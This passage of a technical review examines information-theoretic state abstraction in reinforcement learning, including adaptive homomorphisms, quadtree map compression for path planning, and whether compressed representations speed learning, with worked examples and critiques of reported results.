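Δ is a worst case over states or pairs, but the objective minimises an average. Rosas chose the average because Hausdorff distances are often expensive to compute and because rate-distortion theory works with averages. He also shows how to convert one into the other. A state with probability μ(s) and error Δ adds μ(s)Δ to the average error, so

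worst-case error ≤ average error/μ_min,

where μ_min is the smallest probability of any state. Under a uniform distribution the factor is |S|, and any other distribution makes it larger.

Rosas adds a second condition to his theorem on state values. The average in the objective measures how well a representative state-action pair matches the pair it represents, and it can replace the average of D only if it controls how well whole states match. The action-value bound doesn't need this condition because it uses distances between pairs directly, but its factor for a uniform distribution is then |S||A|.

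In the Four Rooms test below, that factor is 1,664. The policy bound is informative there only if Δ is below 0.025, which is guaranteed only if the average distortion is below 0.000015. The guarantee can't explain good performance at much larger distortions.

The switching rule in the experiments also uses the average. Since the average is never larger than the worst case, the planner switches later than it should under the theorem. If the worst distance is ten times the average, it may run another 45 rounds with labels that already account for most of the bound. This lengthens planning but doesn't make the final policy worse.

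### Tests on three small problems

Rosas tested the method on three problems with known rewards and transitions, using γ = 0.95, λ = 1 and a uniform distribution over state-action pairs. His Four Rooms has 104 cells and four possible goals, one in each room. Moves fail 10% of the time, and after reaching the goal the agent restarts in a random cell with a random goal. Taxi is the standard problem with an added final state. In DoorKey, the agent must fetch a key and open a door to reach the goal.

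The table gives sizes as fractions of the original number of state-action pairs. The last two columns split the adaptive figure into a factor for states and a factor for actions.

| Problem | Pairs | Bisimulation | Exact homomorphism, as reported | Adaptive | States | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 1.0 | 0.952 | 0.318 | 0.368 | 0.864 |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.159 | 0.665 | 0.239 |
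| DoorKey | 1,165 | 1.0 | 0.201 | 0.133 | 0.373 | 0.357 |

Bisimulation merged nothing in any of the three environments. The adaptive method reached optimal performance with a third of the original size or less. It compressed mainly the states in Four Rooms, and states and actions about equally in DoorKey. In Taxi it compressed mainly the actions, which makes sense because picking up and dropping off matter in only a few places. The coarsest labels were too crude for Taxi, where performance improved only at relatively high rates.

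*Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) warns that a small abstraction can leave an agent arbitrarily worse off in the true environment. Rosas guards against this by computing the exact value of each policy in the original MDP. He uses these values to find and report the first abstraction whose policy reaches the optimal return. A planner without access to the optimal return couldn't apply this rule. The range of β also differs between problems (0.02 to 0.10 in Taxi, 6 to 10 in DoorKey), so a user would have to find a suitable range for each new one.

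The experiments don't show a saving in computation either. Each round of the distance calculation has to cover about 4.5 million distinct pairs of state-action pairs in Taxi. Planning without abstraction for the full budget of 100 rounds takes about 300,000 updates of single action values. One round of the distance calculation therefore takes about fifteen times as many updates as solving the problem directly. The method would be worthwhile if the same distances served many planning problems, or if an agent could estimate them from samples with little computation, which Rosas proposes as the next step.

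### What the reported sizes count

The columns of the table use different units. Rosas counts classes for bisimulation and homomorphisms, but reports 2^I for the adaptive method, where I is the information in bits that the labels carry about the pair. This value is the number of equally likely, noiseless labels that would carry the same information. Since I is at most log₂ K for K labels, 2^I never exceeds the number of labels in use.

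The exact homomorphism of the four-state example groups eight pairs into four classes, so the ratio of classes to pairs is 0.5. Two of the classes contain three pairs each and two contain one, so the class labels have an entropy of 1.811 bits, and 2^1.811 is about 3.5. Dividing this by the eight pairs gives 0.44, which is the homomorphism's size under the adaptive method's measure.

Applying that measure to the baselines changes them only a little, so most of their gap to the adaptive method remains. The baselines for Four Rooms and Taxi can be rebuilt from Rosas's descriptions of the problems. In Four Rooms, two moves into a wall from the same cell have the same result, and merging such moves leaves 1,584 of 1,664 pairs, which gives the reported 0.952. Measured by information, the figure is 0.936. The Taxi figure falls from 0.333 to 0.311.

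The rebuilt Taxi figure shows a more serious problem, however. A value of 0.333 corresponds to 1,002 classes, which is exactly the number of distinct combinations of reward and next state in Taxi. Each of the 500 ordinary states occurs with two rewards, the usual −1 and the −10 for an illegal pickup or dropoff, and the final state adds two more combinations. Likewise, DoorKey has 234 such combinations for 1,165 pairs, which gives the reported 0.201.

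These classes merge entering a cell from the left with entering it from the right, which a homomorphism can do only if it also merges the two starting states. If no two Taxi states match, the smallest homomorphism can merge only actions that have the same result from the same state, which leaves 2,313 pairs, or 0.77. The reported baselines for Taxi and DoorKey therefore seem to understate both the size of exact homomorphisms and the adaptive method's advantage.

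Random labels create a bias in the other direction. The quantity I measures what one randomly drawn label conveys about the pair, but the agent computes Q̂ from the exact probabilities p(z|s, a), which can convey far more. In the four-state example, suppose the better action in each state receives the label "good" with probability 0.51 and the other action receives it with probability 0.49. One draw conveys only 0.0003 bits. But if "good" has value 1 and the other label has value 0, the estimates are 0.51 and 0.49, and the agent picks the better action in every state.

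So the 0.159 figure for Taxi doesn't mean the planner stores 478 values instead of 3,006. The solver starts with as many labels as there are pairs and removes only those with a probability below 0.0001, less than a third of the probability of a single pair. The encoder also needs a set of probabilities for every original pair. Rosas notes that these sizes are not the number of labels and doesn't report that number for the adaptive method.

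As a further simplification, the solver assigns one joint label to each state-action pair instead of labelling states first and actions second. It takes the state part of the label from the representative, so the same state can have different state labels for different actions. This produces a compressed table of action values, but it doesn't give the agent a label for its current state before it considers an action.

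### A larger number of machines

Rosas used a second problem, SysAdmin, to study how compression changes with problem size. A controller manages N machines in a ring and can reboot one machine per step or do nothing. Its reward is the fraction of machines running, minus 0.25 if it reboots one. A running machine is more likely to fail if its neighbours are down. There are 2^N states and N + 1 actions. Rosas tested two to seven machines, so the largest problem had 1,024 state-action pairs.

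For each N, Rosas took the first abstraction whose policy earned at least 99% of the return from planning without abstraction. As N grew, these abstractions became smaller relative to the original size, while their distortion stayed roughly constant relative to the largest distance in the problem. He concludes that the labels encode the local structure of the ring rather than whole configurations.

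Exact symmetry would produce a similar trend. Rotating or reflecting the ring, and renaming the reboot actions to match, changes neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities. A homomorphism can therefore merge all rotated and reflected versions of a state. This leaves 3 of 4 states with two machines and 18 of 128 with seven, so the fraction of states remaining falls from 75% to 14% with no loss of value.

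Rosas also measured which features of the ring the labels describe. Among state features, the labels carried the most information, 1.2 bits on average, about the number of times each pattern of three neighbouring machines occurs. The next strongest were the counts of patterns of two neighbours, the number of failed machines and the length of the longest run of failures. All four features stay the same when the ring is rotated, as one would expect if the labels captured the symmetry. Rosas gives no homomorphism baseline for SysAdmin, so it is unclear how much of the compression goes beyond what exact merging would achieve.

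## Compressed maps for path planning

Rosas's labels can group any state-action pairs that are close in distance. *Information-Theoretic Abstractions for Planning in Agents with Computational Constraints* (Larsson, Maity and Tsiotras, 2020) compresses a robot's map and allows far fewer groupings, so that the pieces can be used as places. The map is a square grid with 2^ℓ cells on each side. An abstraction starts with the whole map as one block and can repeatedly split any block into four equal squares, down to single cells. The splits form a tree called a quadtree, and the blocks at the ends of its branches are the labels. Open ground can stay in a few large blocks while the area around an obstacle is split into small ones.

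The source S is the robot's cell, which the authors take to be uniformly distributed. The robot has only a probability that each cell is occupied, and the relevant variable Y is whether it is. Among all the trees, they look for the one that minimises the information bottleneck objective

I(S; Sφ) − β I(Sφ; Y).

### What a split gains

Let p(t) be the probability of block t, w_i the share of that probability in its i-th quarter, q_i the average occupancy probability in that quarter, and q the average over the block. Splitting t adds

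ΔI_S(t) = p(t) H(w_1, …, w_4)

to the rate and

ΔI_Y(t) = p(t) [h(q) − Σ_i w_i h(q_i)]

to the information about occupancy. The expression in brackets is the average drop in uncertainty about occupancy from learning which quarter the robot is in.

In an example map of four equally likely cells, one is certainly occupied and three are certainly empty. Splitting the map into these cells adds 2 bits to the rate and provides h(1/4) = 0.811 bits of information about occupancy, so the split is worthwhile when β exceeds 2/0.811, or 2.47. If each cell's occupancy is known with only 90% certainty, the information gain falls to 0.412 bits and the threshold rises to 4.85. A quadtree must either keep all four cells separate or merge them all. Without this restriction, the bottleneck could merge only the three empty cells, which in the noiseless case would need just 0.811 bits and be worthwhile when β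 exceeds 1.

Some splits are worthwhile only because of the splits that follow. Suppose a 4-by-4 map is a checkerboard of full and empty cells. Each quarter is half full, so splitting the map into quarters adds 2 bits to the description and gives no information about occupancy. Splitting one quarter into cells adds 0.5 bits and gives 0.25 bits of information about occupancy. All five splits together add 4 bits and give 1 bit of information, which is worthwhile when β exceeds 4. A greedy search that scores each split by its own gain never splits the map into quarters, however large β is.

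Q-tree search, an algorithm that the same researchers had published earlier, takes later splits into account. It works upwards from the smallest blocks and computes

Q(t) = min{ ΔI_S(t) − β ΔI_Y(t) + Σ Q(t′), 0 },

where the sum is over the four quarters t′ of t, and single cells have Q = 0. It then starts from the whole map and splits every block it reaches for which Q is negative. On the checkerboard, Q for the whole map is min{4 − β, 0}.

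Unlike DIBS, the algorithm always finds an optimal solution. The gain from a split depends only on the block itself, so the best way to divide one block doesn't depend on how the tree divides the others. The running time grows in proportion to the number of cells.

### Planning a path through the blocks

To plan a path, Larsson and colleagues treat the blocks as the vertices of a graph and connect those that share a side. Entering a single cell adds a weight of λ₁ + λ₂ p(occupied) to the path if the cell's occupancy probability is at most a tolerance ε. Any other cell counts as an obstacle and adds a weight of M, which is set higher than the total weight of a map full of permitted cells. Entering a block adds the sum of its cells' weights. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, then finds the sequence of blocks from start to goal with the lowest total weight.

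The planner repeats this for a series of increasing values of β, each of which gives the same tree or a finer one. Larsson and colleagues prove that the cost of the best path never rises from one tree to the next. Splitting a block doesn't change the cost of a path that avoids it, and a path that crossed the block can now go through some of its four quarters, which can't cost more than going through all four.

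The second guarantee is that once the planner has found a feasible path, it will also find one on every finer tree. A path is feasible if its cost is less than M, which happens exactly when every cell in every block on it is permitted, so the robot can take any route inside those blocks. However, a coarse map may have no feasible path when the real map does, because a single obstacle closes a whole block even if there is plenty of room to pass.

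Nothing guarantees how close the cost on a given tree is to the optimum. As β grows without limit, the cost reaches that of the best path on the full grid if the tree eventually splits into single cells. The tree splits this far only if no two-by-two block at the finest level has the same occupancy probability in all four cells. An empty map of 128 by 128 cells stays in one block for every β. The cost of its abstract path counts all 16,384 cells, although a robot going from corner to corner needs only 255, so the cost is about 64 times the optimum.

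That example also shows that the abstract cost can be much higher than the cost of the route the robot takes. In an empty 8-by-8 block, the planner counts all 64 cells, but a straight path across it passes through only 8. The abstract cost is an upper limit on the cost of a route through the chosen blocks.

### A test with 16,384 cells

Tests of the method used a 128-by-128 map with ε = 0.5, λ₁ = 0.001 and λ₂ = 1, and averaged the results over 200 random pairs of start and goal.

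| Share of the original vertices | Approximate number of blocks | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 15% to 18% | 2,500 to 2,900 | First path guaranteed to be feasible |
| 70% | 11,500 | Abstract cost within 30% of the optimum |
| 100% | 16,384 | Optimal cost |

They made sure that the condition for reaching the optimum held. With these weights, the cost depends mostly on occupancy. Entering a cell with a 1% chance of being occupied costs as much as entering eleven that are certainly empty, so the test provides little evidence about finding short paths.

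They also timed the whole procedure, including building the tree, against Dijkstra's algorithm on the full grid. On the 128-by-128 map, finding a feasible path with about 15% of the vertices was faster than a full search. On a 512-by-512 map, compression saved time when the compressed map kept up to about 65% of the vertices, and this range was narrower on smaller maps. It follows that on the 128-by-128 map, getting within 30% of the optimal cost took longer than finding the optimum directly.

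Compression can reduce the time to plan a single path by at most a logarithmic factor. On a grid with N cells, Dijkstra's algorithm takes time of order N log N, while Q-tree search takes time of order N because building the tree requires looking at every cell. The timings assume that the robot builds a new tree for each path. It would save more time by reusing one tree for many paths.

### Setting a budget instead of β

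The same β can keep very different amounts of information on different maps, which is a problem for a robot with fixed resources. *Information-Theoretic Abstractions for Resource-Constrained Agents via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Larsson, Maity and Tsiotras, 2021) therefore lets the user either cap I(S; Sφ) and maximise I(Sφ; Y), or set a minimum for I(Sφ; Y) and minimise I(S; Sφ). Each block that could be split has a variable equal to 1 if it is split and 0 if it is left whole, and a block can be split only if the block containing it is split. Both kinds of information are sums over the splits, so the problem is an integer linear program.

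A 128-by-128 map needs 5,461 variables, and the number of variables grows in proportion to the number of cells. The time to solve such a program can grow much faster in the worst case. A test that involved no path planning used a map of land elevation, where Y indicated whether a cell was high ground. There, 7.6% of the original nodes kept 89% of the information, and 18.5% kept 97%.

Larsson, Maity and Tsiotras (2025), in *A Dual Approach for Hierarchical Information-Theoretic Tree Abstractions*, try to avoid the integer program by finding a β that corresponds to a given floor D. For any β, the quantity

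d(β) = Q(whole map) + βD

is a lower limit on the bits needed to reach the floor. Their algorithm works up the tree to find every β at which the optimal tree changes, and then picks the one with the highest d(β). The formulas they print for the split gains leave out the factor p(t). Without it, identifying a cell on the checkerboard would take 10 bits instead of 4.

The checkerboard also shows why the two methods can disagree. With a floor of 0.5 bits, the integer program splits the map into quarters and two of the quarters into cells, using 3 bits and 10 blocks. No β produces this tree, because a single block is optimal up to β = 4 and splitting everything is optimal above it. The dual method picks β = 4, where d(β) is 2 bits. To meet the floor, the user has to raise β slightly and accept all 16 cells, at 4 bits. Larsson and colleagues bound this excess by β times the surplus information,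 which here is 4 × 0.5 = 2 bits. The actual excess is 4 − 3 = 1 bit.

They prove that the dual method gives an exact solution to the constrained problem only if the floor equals the information kept by one of the trees that Q-tree search can produce. In their test on a 128-by-128 map, this happened only at a floor of zero.

| Method | What the user sets | What it solves exactly | How it scales |
|---|---|---|---|
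| Q-tree search | β | The combined objective | In proportion to the number of cells |
| Integer program | A limit on bits or a floor on information | The constrained problem | Variables in proportion to cells; time can grow much faster |
| Dual method | A floor on information | The choice of β; the constrained problem only for certain floors | One pass up the tree, with sorting; no running times reported |

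None of the three limits the number of blocks, which determines how long Dijkstra's algorithm takes. On a 128-by-128 map, splitting one quarter of the map adds 0.5 bits and splitting a two-by-two block adds 0.0005 bits, but each split adds three blocks. Applying the same penalty to every split would measure planning effort better, and Q-tree search would work just as well with that penalty.

### Letting the agent choose its resolution

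Quadtree methods fix the robot's resolution before each search. In their 2017 work on penalizing information in a policy, Larsson and colleagues let the agent change resolution as it moves. Their MDP has the 16 fine cells of a 4-by-4 grid and four coarse cells that each cover a quarter of it. The agent can move or switch between levels. The reward is −0.55 for a move on the fine level, −0.15 for a move on the coarse level, 2 for reaching the goal and −10 for hitting an obstacle.

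Without a limit on information, the agent stays on the fine level and its policy has a value of −4.22 from the start state. At β = 0.5, the value is −4.33 if the default distribution over actions is also optimised and −7.39 if it is fixed. At β = 0.05, the values are −10.5 and −11 respectively, and the agent plans more on the coarse level. But the designers chose the coarse cells and reduced the penalty for moving between them, so the experiment doesn't show that limited information alone would produce such a hierarchy.

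### When occupancy misses what matters

In the 2017 MDP, the agent changes resolution according to reward. The quadtree's resolution depends only on occupancy, which can be a poor guide to which cells matter for a path.

Suppose a wall two cells thick divides the map, and its only gap is one cell wide. The sensors measure the gap poorly, so gap cells have an occupancy probability of 0.49 and wall cells 0.51. With ε = 0.5, the robot may use the gap but not the wall. If two cells of each kind share a two-by-two block, splitting it lowers the uncertainty about occupancy by only h(0.5) − h(0.49) = 0.0003 bits for every 2 bits of rate. The block stays whole, and the planner finds no feasible path to the other side, until β reaches about 6,900.

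Suppose there is also a sealed storeroom that no path can enter. Splitting a two-by-two block there with two full and two empty cells gives 1 bit of occupancy information for every 2 bits of rate, so once Q-tree search reaches the block, it splits it for any β above 2. As β increases, the map therefore shows the storeroom in detail long before it shows a way through the wall.

Giving the area around the gap more weight in the source distribution wouldn't change the threshold for splitting that block, because p(t) multiplies both the gain and the cost. A different relevant variable would help. If Y is whether a cell is permitted, the block with the gap and the one in the storeroom split equally readily. To favour the gap, Y would have to reflect the possible paths. It could be whether a cell lies on the best path, for example, but determining that requires solving the planning problem first.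 Larsson and colleagues leave the choice of variable to future work.

Another option is to use the search to choose where to refine, as Rosas does with the planner's error. The planner could split the blocks that obstruct its current best path, which would soon open the gap. The tree would no longer be optimal for the bottleneck objective, but the path cost and feasibility guarantees would still hold because their proofs apply to any sequence of splits.

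## Whether compressed states make learning easier

The robot in the last section starts with a map. An agent without one has to learn by trial and error what its actions do, and compression might reduce the number of trials. Abel wants an abstraction to allow near-optimal behaviour, be efficient to construct, and shorten planning or learning. Most bounds on value loss concern only the first requirement, and an agent may never learn a good policy even if its labels allow one.

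### Pooling trials

Merging states can speed up learning because a trial in one state then also counts for the states merged with it. Suppose the agent in the four-state example doesn't know the rewards, and each reward includes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2. The agent tries each action four times in each state, then always takes the action with the higher average reward for each label. Comparing immediate rewards is enough because actions don't affect the next state.

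If every state has its own label, the agent picks the wrong action in a given state with probability 0.24. If s1, s2 and s3 share a label, the agent has twelve trials of each action under that label, and the probability of picking the wrong action in one of those states falls to 0.11.

| Grouping | Bits | Expected value loss after four trials | Value loss with unlimited trials |
|---|---|---|---|
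| Four separate states | 2 | 2.40 | 0 |
| s1, s2, s3 together | 0.811 | 1.43 | 0 |
| s1, s2, s4 together | 0.811 | 3.95 | 2.5 |
| All four together | 0 | 3.70 | 2.5 |

The two groupings with 0.811 bits have opposite effects, so the number of bits alone doesn't determine whether an agent learns faster. The gain also depends on trying both actions equally often in each state. Both actions earn 2 more reward in s3 than in s1, so if more of the trials of b fell in s3, b would look better than it is.

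### When labels hide the consequences of an action

Pooling is riskier when actions affect later states. Li, Walsh and Littman warned that Q-learning can settle on a suboptimal policy if it uses best-action classes as its states. Q-learning is a standard method that keeps an estimate Q(z, a) for each label and action. After each step, it moves the estimate towards

r + γ max_a′ Q(z′, a′),

where r is the reward just received and z′ is the next label.

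Suppose each episode has two steps. At the start, action a earns nothing and leads to a rich room, while action b earns 2 and leads to a poor room. In the rich room, a earns 10 and b earns 9. In the poor room, a earns 1 and b earns nothing. With γ = 0.9 and the best action in the second step, a is worth 9 at the start and b is worth 2.9, so a is the best action in all three states. Best-action equivalence therefore gives them the same label, which takes no bits and still allows the optimal policy.

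Q-learning with this label settles on b. At the start, b earns 2 more than a, and Q-learning assigns the same value to what follows either action because the two rooms have the same label. In the rooms, a earns 1 more than b. Half of all steps happen at the start and half in a room, so Q(z, b) ends up above Q(z, a) by (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. If the agent tries both actions equally often, the estimates settle at 5.91 for b and 5.41 for a. Any other fixed mix gives the same difference. Even with more data, an agent that follows these estimates always takes b and earns 2 instead of 9.

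The label isn't a Markov state, because what follows it depends on what came before. If the agent took a from the start, taking a again earns 10, but if it took b, taking a earns only 1. An agent that remembered its last action could tell the rooms apart. An agent without memory could still play whole episodes with each action, compare the total returns, and find that a does better. The failure comes from using the label's average value to estimate the next state's value.

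The order in which the agent explores can also matter. The R-Max algorithm assumes an action is as good as possible until the agent has tried it a set number of times. It then plans with the average results of those trials and, in its usual form, stops updating them. If the agent alternates between the two actions, beginning with a, it always tries a at the start and b in the rich room. In the resulting model, b earns 9, while a earns nothing and leads back to the same label, so the agent takes b from then on. It also settles on b if it alternates beginning with b. But if it finishes its trials of a before it tries b, the average rewards are 5 for a and 1 for b, and it finds the optimal policy.

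Abel and colleagues showed in their 2018 paper on lifelong learning that a state abstraction can make an agent perform worse in pathological cases. Abel later reported results from 50 runs on one of these cases, a "three chain" MDP that he uses in a proof.

Stricter conditions rule out the failure in the two-room example. Under Q*-equivalence, the labels may still not be Markov, but when the values are correct, the expected update target is the same for every state that shares a label. Q-learning therefore converges to the correct values, no matter how often the agent visits each of those states. For an ε-abstraction, if the agent explores in a fixed way, Q-learning converges to the values of an averaged model, so the earlier bound of 2ε/(1 − γ)² applies to the resulting policy. These results don't limit the number of trials that learning takes. Under bisimulation, however, the labels form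 an MDP, so any limit on the number of trials an algorithm needs in an MDP holds with the number of labels in place of the number of states.

### Sharing an abstraction across tasks

The safer conditions depend on Q* or on a model, which an agent doesn't have when it starts to learn. The value buckets described earlier avoid this problem by using tasks the agent has already solved. Abel and colleagues show that an agent can acquire such an abstraction efficiently and that it preserves near-optimal behaviour. In experiments on simple domains, the abstraction also reduced the number of samples the agent needed. Abel's test problems include families of tasks based on Four Rooms and Upworld.

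Solving the earlier tasks also takes data. Suppose an agent has solved n randomly drawn tasks exactly and merges two states if they share their buckets in all of them. A pair that shares its buckets in fewer than 95% of tasks passes this test with probability below 0.95ⁿ. With 1,000 states there are 499,500 pairs, so by this argument the agent needs 315 tasks to keep the chance of merging any such pair below 5%. The required number of tasks grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, but the abstraction saves data overall only if many more tasks follow.

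### Learning a small model from images

*Learning Discrete State Abstractions With Deep Variational Inference* (Biza, Platt and colleagues, 2020) uses an information bottleneck to learn abstract states from images. A network turns each image into a short code, and a linear layer uses the code to predict the value of every action. The target values come from a deep Q-network that has already learned the task.

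The information penalty compares the codes with a hidden Markov model. In this model, each of K abstract states produces codes scattered around its own centre, and a table for each action gives the probabilities of moving between abstract states. Training adjusts the centres and tables along with the network, producing a small MDP in which an agent can plan for new goals.

Biza and colleagues prove that under idealised conditions, including deterministic transitions and a large enough number K of available abstract states, every optimal solution is a bisimulation. The smallest value of their loss is β log K, where β is the weight on compression. This value is the same however many of the K states the solution uses, because the model gives all K the same fixed starting probability. DIBS has a term that favours common labels, but their loss has no comparable term that favours using fewer abstract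 states.

Column World is a grid with 30 rows and three columns where only the column matters, so three abstract states would be enough. When allowed six (K = 6), the bottleneck method always used all six. It still needed much less data than a baseline that first learned a model of the environment and then merged similar states. The baseline didn't reduce the 90 states until it had more than 11,000 transitions. However, the bottleneck method also received values from a trained Q-network, and the comparison doesn't count the experience used to train that network.

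In a second test, a simulated robot picked up and stacked objects on a 4-by-4 grid, which it saw as depth images. After training on stacking two objects, the robot used the abstract model to plan for new goals. It put two objects in a row in 98.6% of attempts and diagonally in 98%, compared with 19.4% and 15.4% for a random policy. The robot needed no further training for these goals, although the training data had to contain examples of them. Performance was worse on tasks that needed more abstract states than the model had. When trained to build two stacks of two objects, the robot succeeded in only 46.2% of attempts.

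A third test, on simplified Atari games, separates representing a policy from finding one. For each game, Biza and colleagues averaged the Q-network's values over the states that shared a learned label and had the agent choose actions using those averages. Separately, they had the agent plan with the labels and the learned transition tables.

| Game | Original Q-network | Averaged values | Planning with the labels | Random actions |
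|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 14 | 19.08 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Space Invaders | 55 | 20.52 | 5.81 | 3.06 |
| Freeway | 54 | 36.21 | 34.95 | 0.2 |
| Asterix | 20 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.5 |

In Breakout, the labels could represent a policy that scored higher than the original network, although scores varied widely. Planning with the same labels did hardly better than acting at random. Errors in the transition tables may explain this just as well as non-Markov labels would, since the errors build up over a long game.

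In these tests, Biza and colleagues varied the amount of data, the tasks and the form of the penalty, but didn't vary compression to see how it affected learning. A related method by Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2022), which Rosas cites, distils a policy into a variational abstraction of the MDP with formal guarantees. Distillation can't make learning that policy faster because it starts from a policy an agent has already learned.

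### Leaving out distractions

An agent that learns from images also has to decide what to ignore. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021), Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues find that two common objectives that maximise forms of mutual information can omit information an agent needs in a general MDP. They prove that a third objective is sufficient for both learning and representing the optimal policy. In their experiments with visual inputs, this difference could substantially affect the agent's performance.

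Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, train a representation called VIBES to predict rewards and its own next value. Dreamer, a widely used method for learning a model of the environment, also reconstructs the image, so it uses capacity on moving backgrounds. VIBES drops the reconstruction and adds a second network, the adversary, that predicts the next representation from the full history of observations and actions. The model predicts it from only the current representation and action. If the adversary predicts better than the model, the representation is missing relevant information, and the loss increases.

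If a code can be exactly sufficient for predicting rewards and next codes, the best solutions group histories into bisimulation classes. Freed and colleagues also prove that the codes they use can't be exactly sufficient in any interesting task. The encoder adds Gaussian noise, so any history can produce any code, even if the probability is tiny, and exact sufficiency would require the same rewards after every history. Their more general theorem shows that training reduces the information about rewards and next codes that is in the history but missing from the code. They haven't derived a bound on value loss from this.

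The VIBES experiments used six control tasks with video backgrounds, changing colours and a moving camera. The score is an average over the tasks after 500,000 steps, measured on backgrounds the agents hadn't seen in training.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 |
| HRSSM, the best earlier method tested | 599 |
| VIBES with image reconstruction in place of the adversary | 417 |
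| DreamerV3 | 277 |

VIBES had its largest advantage in a task where an arm must reach a randomly placed goal, scoring 930 against 598 for the best earlier method. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods emphasise what the agent's actions can influence, and so leave out the goal's position even though it determines the reward.

There is also some evidence that VIBES needs less data. In two robot-arm tasks, it used about 100,000 interactions with the environment, while the larger DreamerV3 model used about 203,000. VIBES scored 562 and 757 on these tasks, and DreamerV3 scored 607 and 851. The score differences weren't statistically significant, but with six runs per method, this is weak evidence that the two perform equally well.

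It is less clear that compression caused these gains. Each code is a vector of 50 numbers with a squared length of 1 before noise with a variance of 0.0001 is added to each number. By the formula for a Gaussian channel, a code can carry at most 25 log₂(1 + 1/0.005), or about 191 bits. The robot-arm tasks use 88 background scenes, and identifying one takes only 6.5 bits, so a code could identify the scene. Yet in the cube-lifting task, only 8% of the codes most similar to a given one came from the same scene, compared with 41% for DreamerV3 and about 1% expected by chance.

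Freed and colleagues argue that the noise and the fixed length of the code create pressure to discard backgrounds, but they didn't vary either one. The version with image reconstruction had the same limit on bits and scored 284 points lower. The experiments therefore show the effect of changing what the code has to predict, but not the effect of a tighter or looser limit.

VIBES also has limited transfer. It works with new backgrounds, but a new reward may depend on information the code has left out, in which case the agent has to learn the representation again.

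### Compression and transfer

*Learning State Abstractions for Transfer in Continuous Control* (2020) describes learning the labels from a demonstrator instead. It gives a bound on how much value the policy on the labels loses relative to the demonstrator's, including in states outside the training data. The bound concerns representation and doesn't limit the number of trials an agent needs to learn a new task with the labels. It also relies on a corollary of the 2019 lemma that leaves out most later losses, so it needs the same kind of repair.

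In *A Theoretical Analysis of Information Bottlenecks for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Clauw, Polani and Catenacci Volpi (2025) consider an agent that trains on several tasks and then acts in new ones without further training. They prove a bound on its generalisation error in terms of excess information, which is information in the code that doesn't help predict the policy. They also propose measures of how well a policy is likely to transfer, based on differences in actions, rewards and dynamics. The work is theoretical and ends with ideas for experiments.

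However, removing excess information can make learning harder. In the two-room example, the single label contains no excess information because the best action is always the same. Labels that distinguish the rooms do contain excess information, but Q-learning needs them to discover that action a is better at the start. An agent may therefore need information while learning that it can discard once it knows the best action.

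*Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports an experiment that varied β, the weight on compression, where a larger β means fewer bits. Each agent trained on three random mazes and then moved to a fourth. With β = 0.05, the agent reached a near-optimal average reward of 0.9 about twice as fast as one with no bottleneck. With β = 0.0001, it did about as well as the agent with no bottleneck. This weaker compression setting is a useful control because the agent with no bottleneck also lacked the random encoder, which could itself have affected learning. But three settings are too few to show how far compression can go before it slows learning.

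Other experiments that varied β do not settle whether compressed states make learning easier. In the 2019 Breakout experiment, the agent learned from an expert's actions instead of rewards. Rosas varied the resolution during planning with a known model and left learning without a model to future work.

A direct test would keep the network, the prediction task and the training environments the same and vary only the number of bits, ranging from too few for acting well up to almost all of them. It would count all the experience used, including the experience used to train any expert or Q-network that the labels depend on. It would also compare representations with the same number of bits, because the choice of which states to group matters too. In the four-state example with noisy rewards, two groupings both have 0.811 bits, but one reduces the expected loss by 40% compared with keeping all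 states separate, and the other raises it by 65%.
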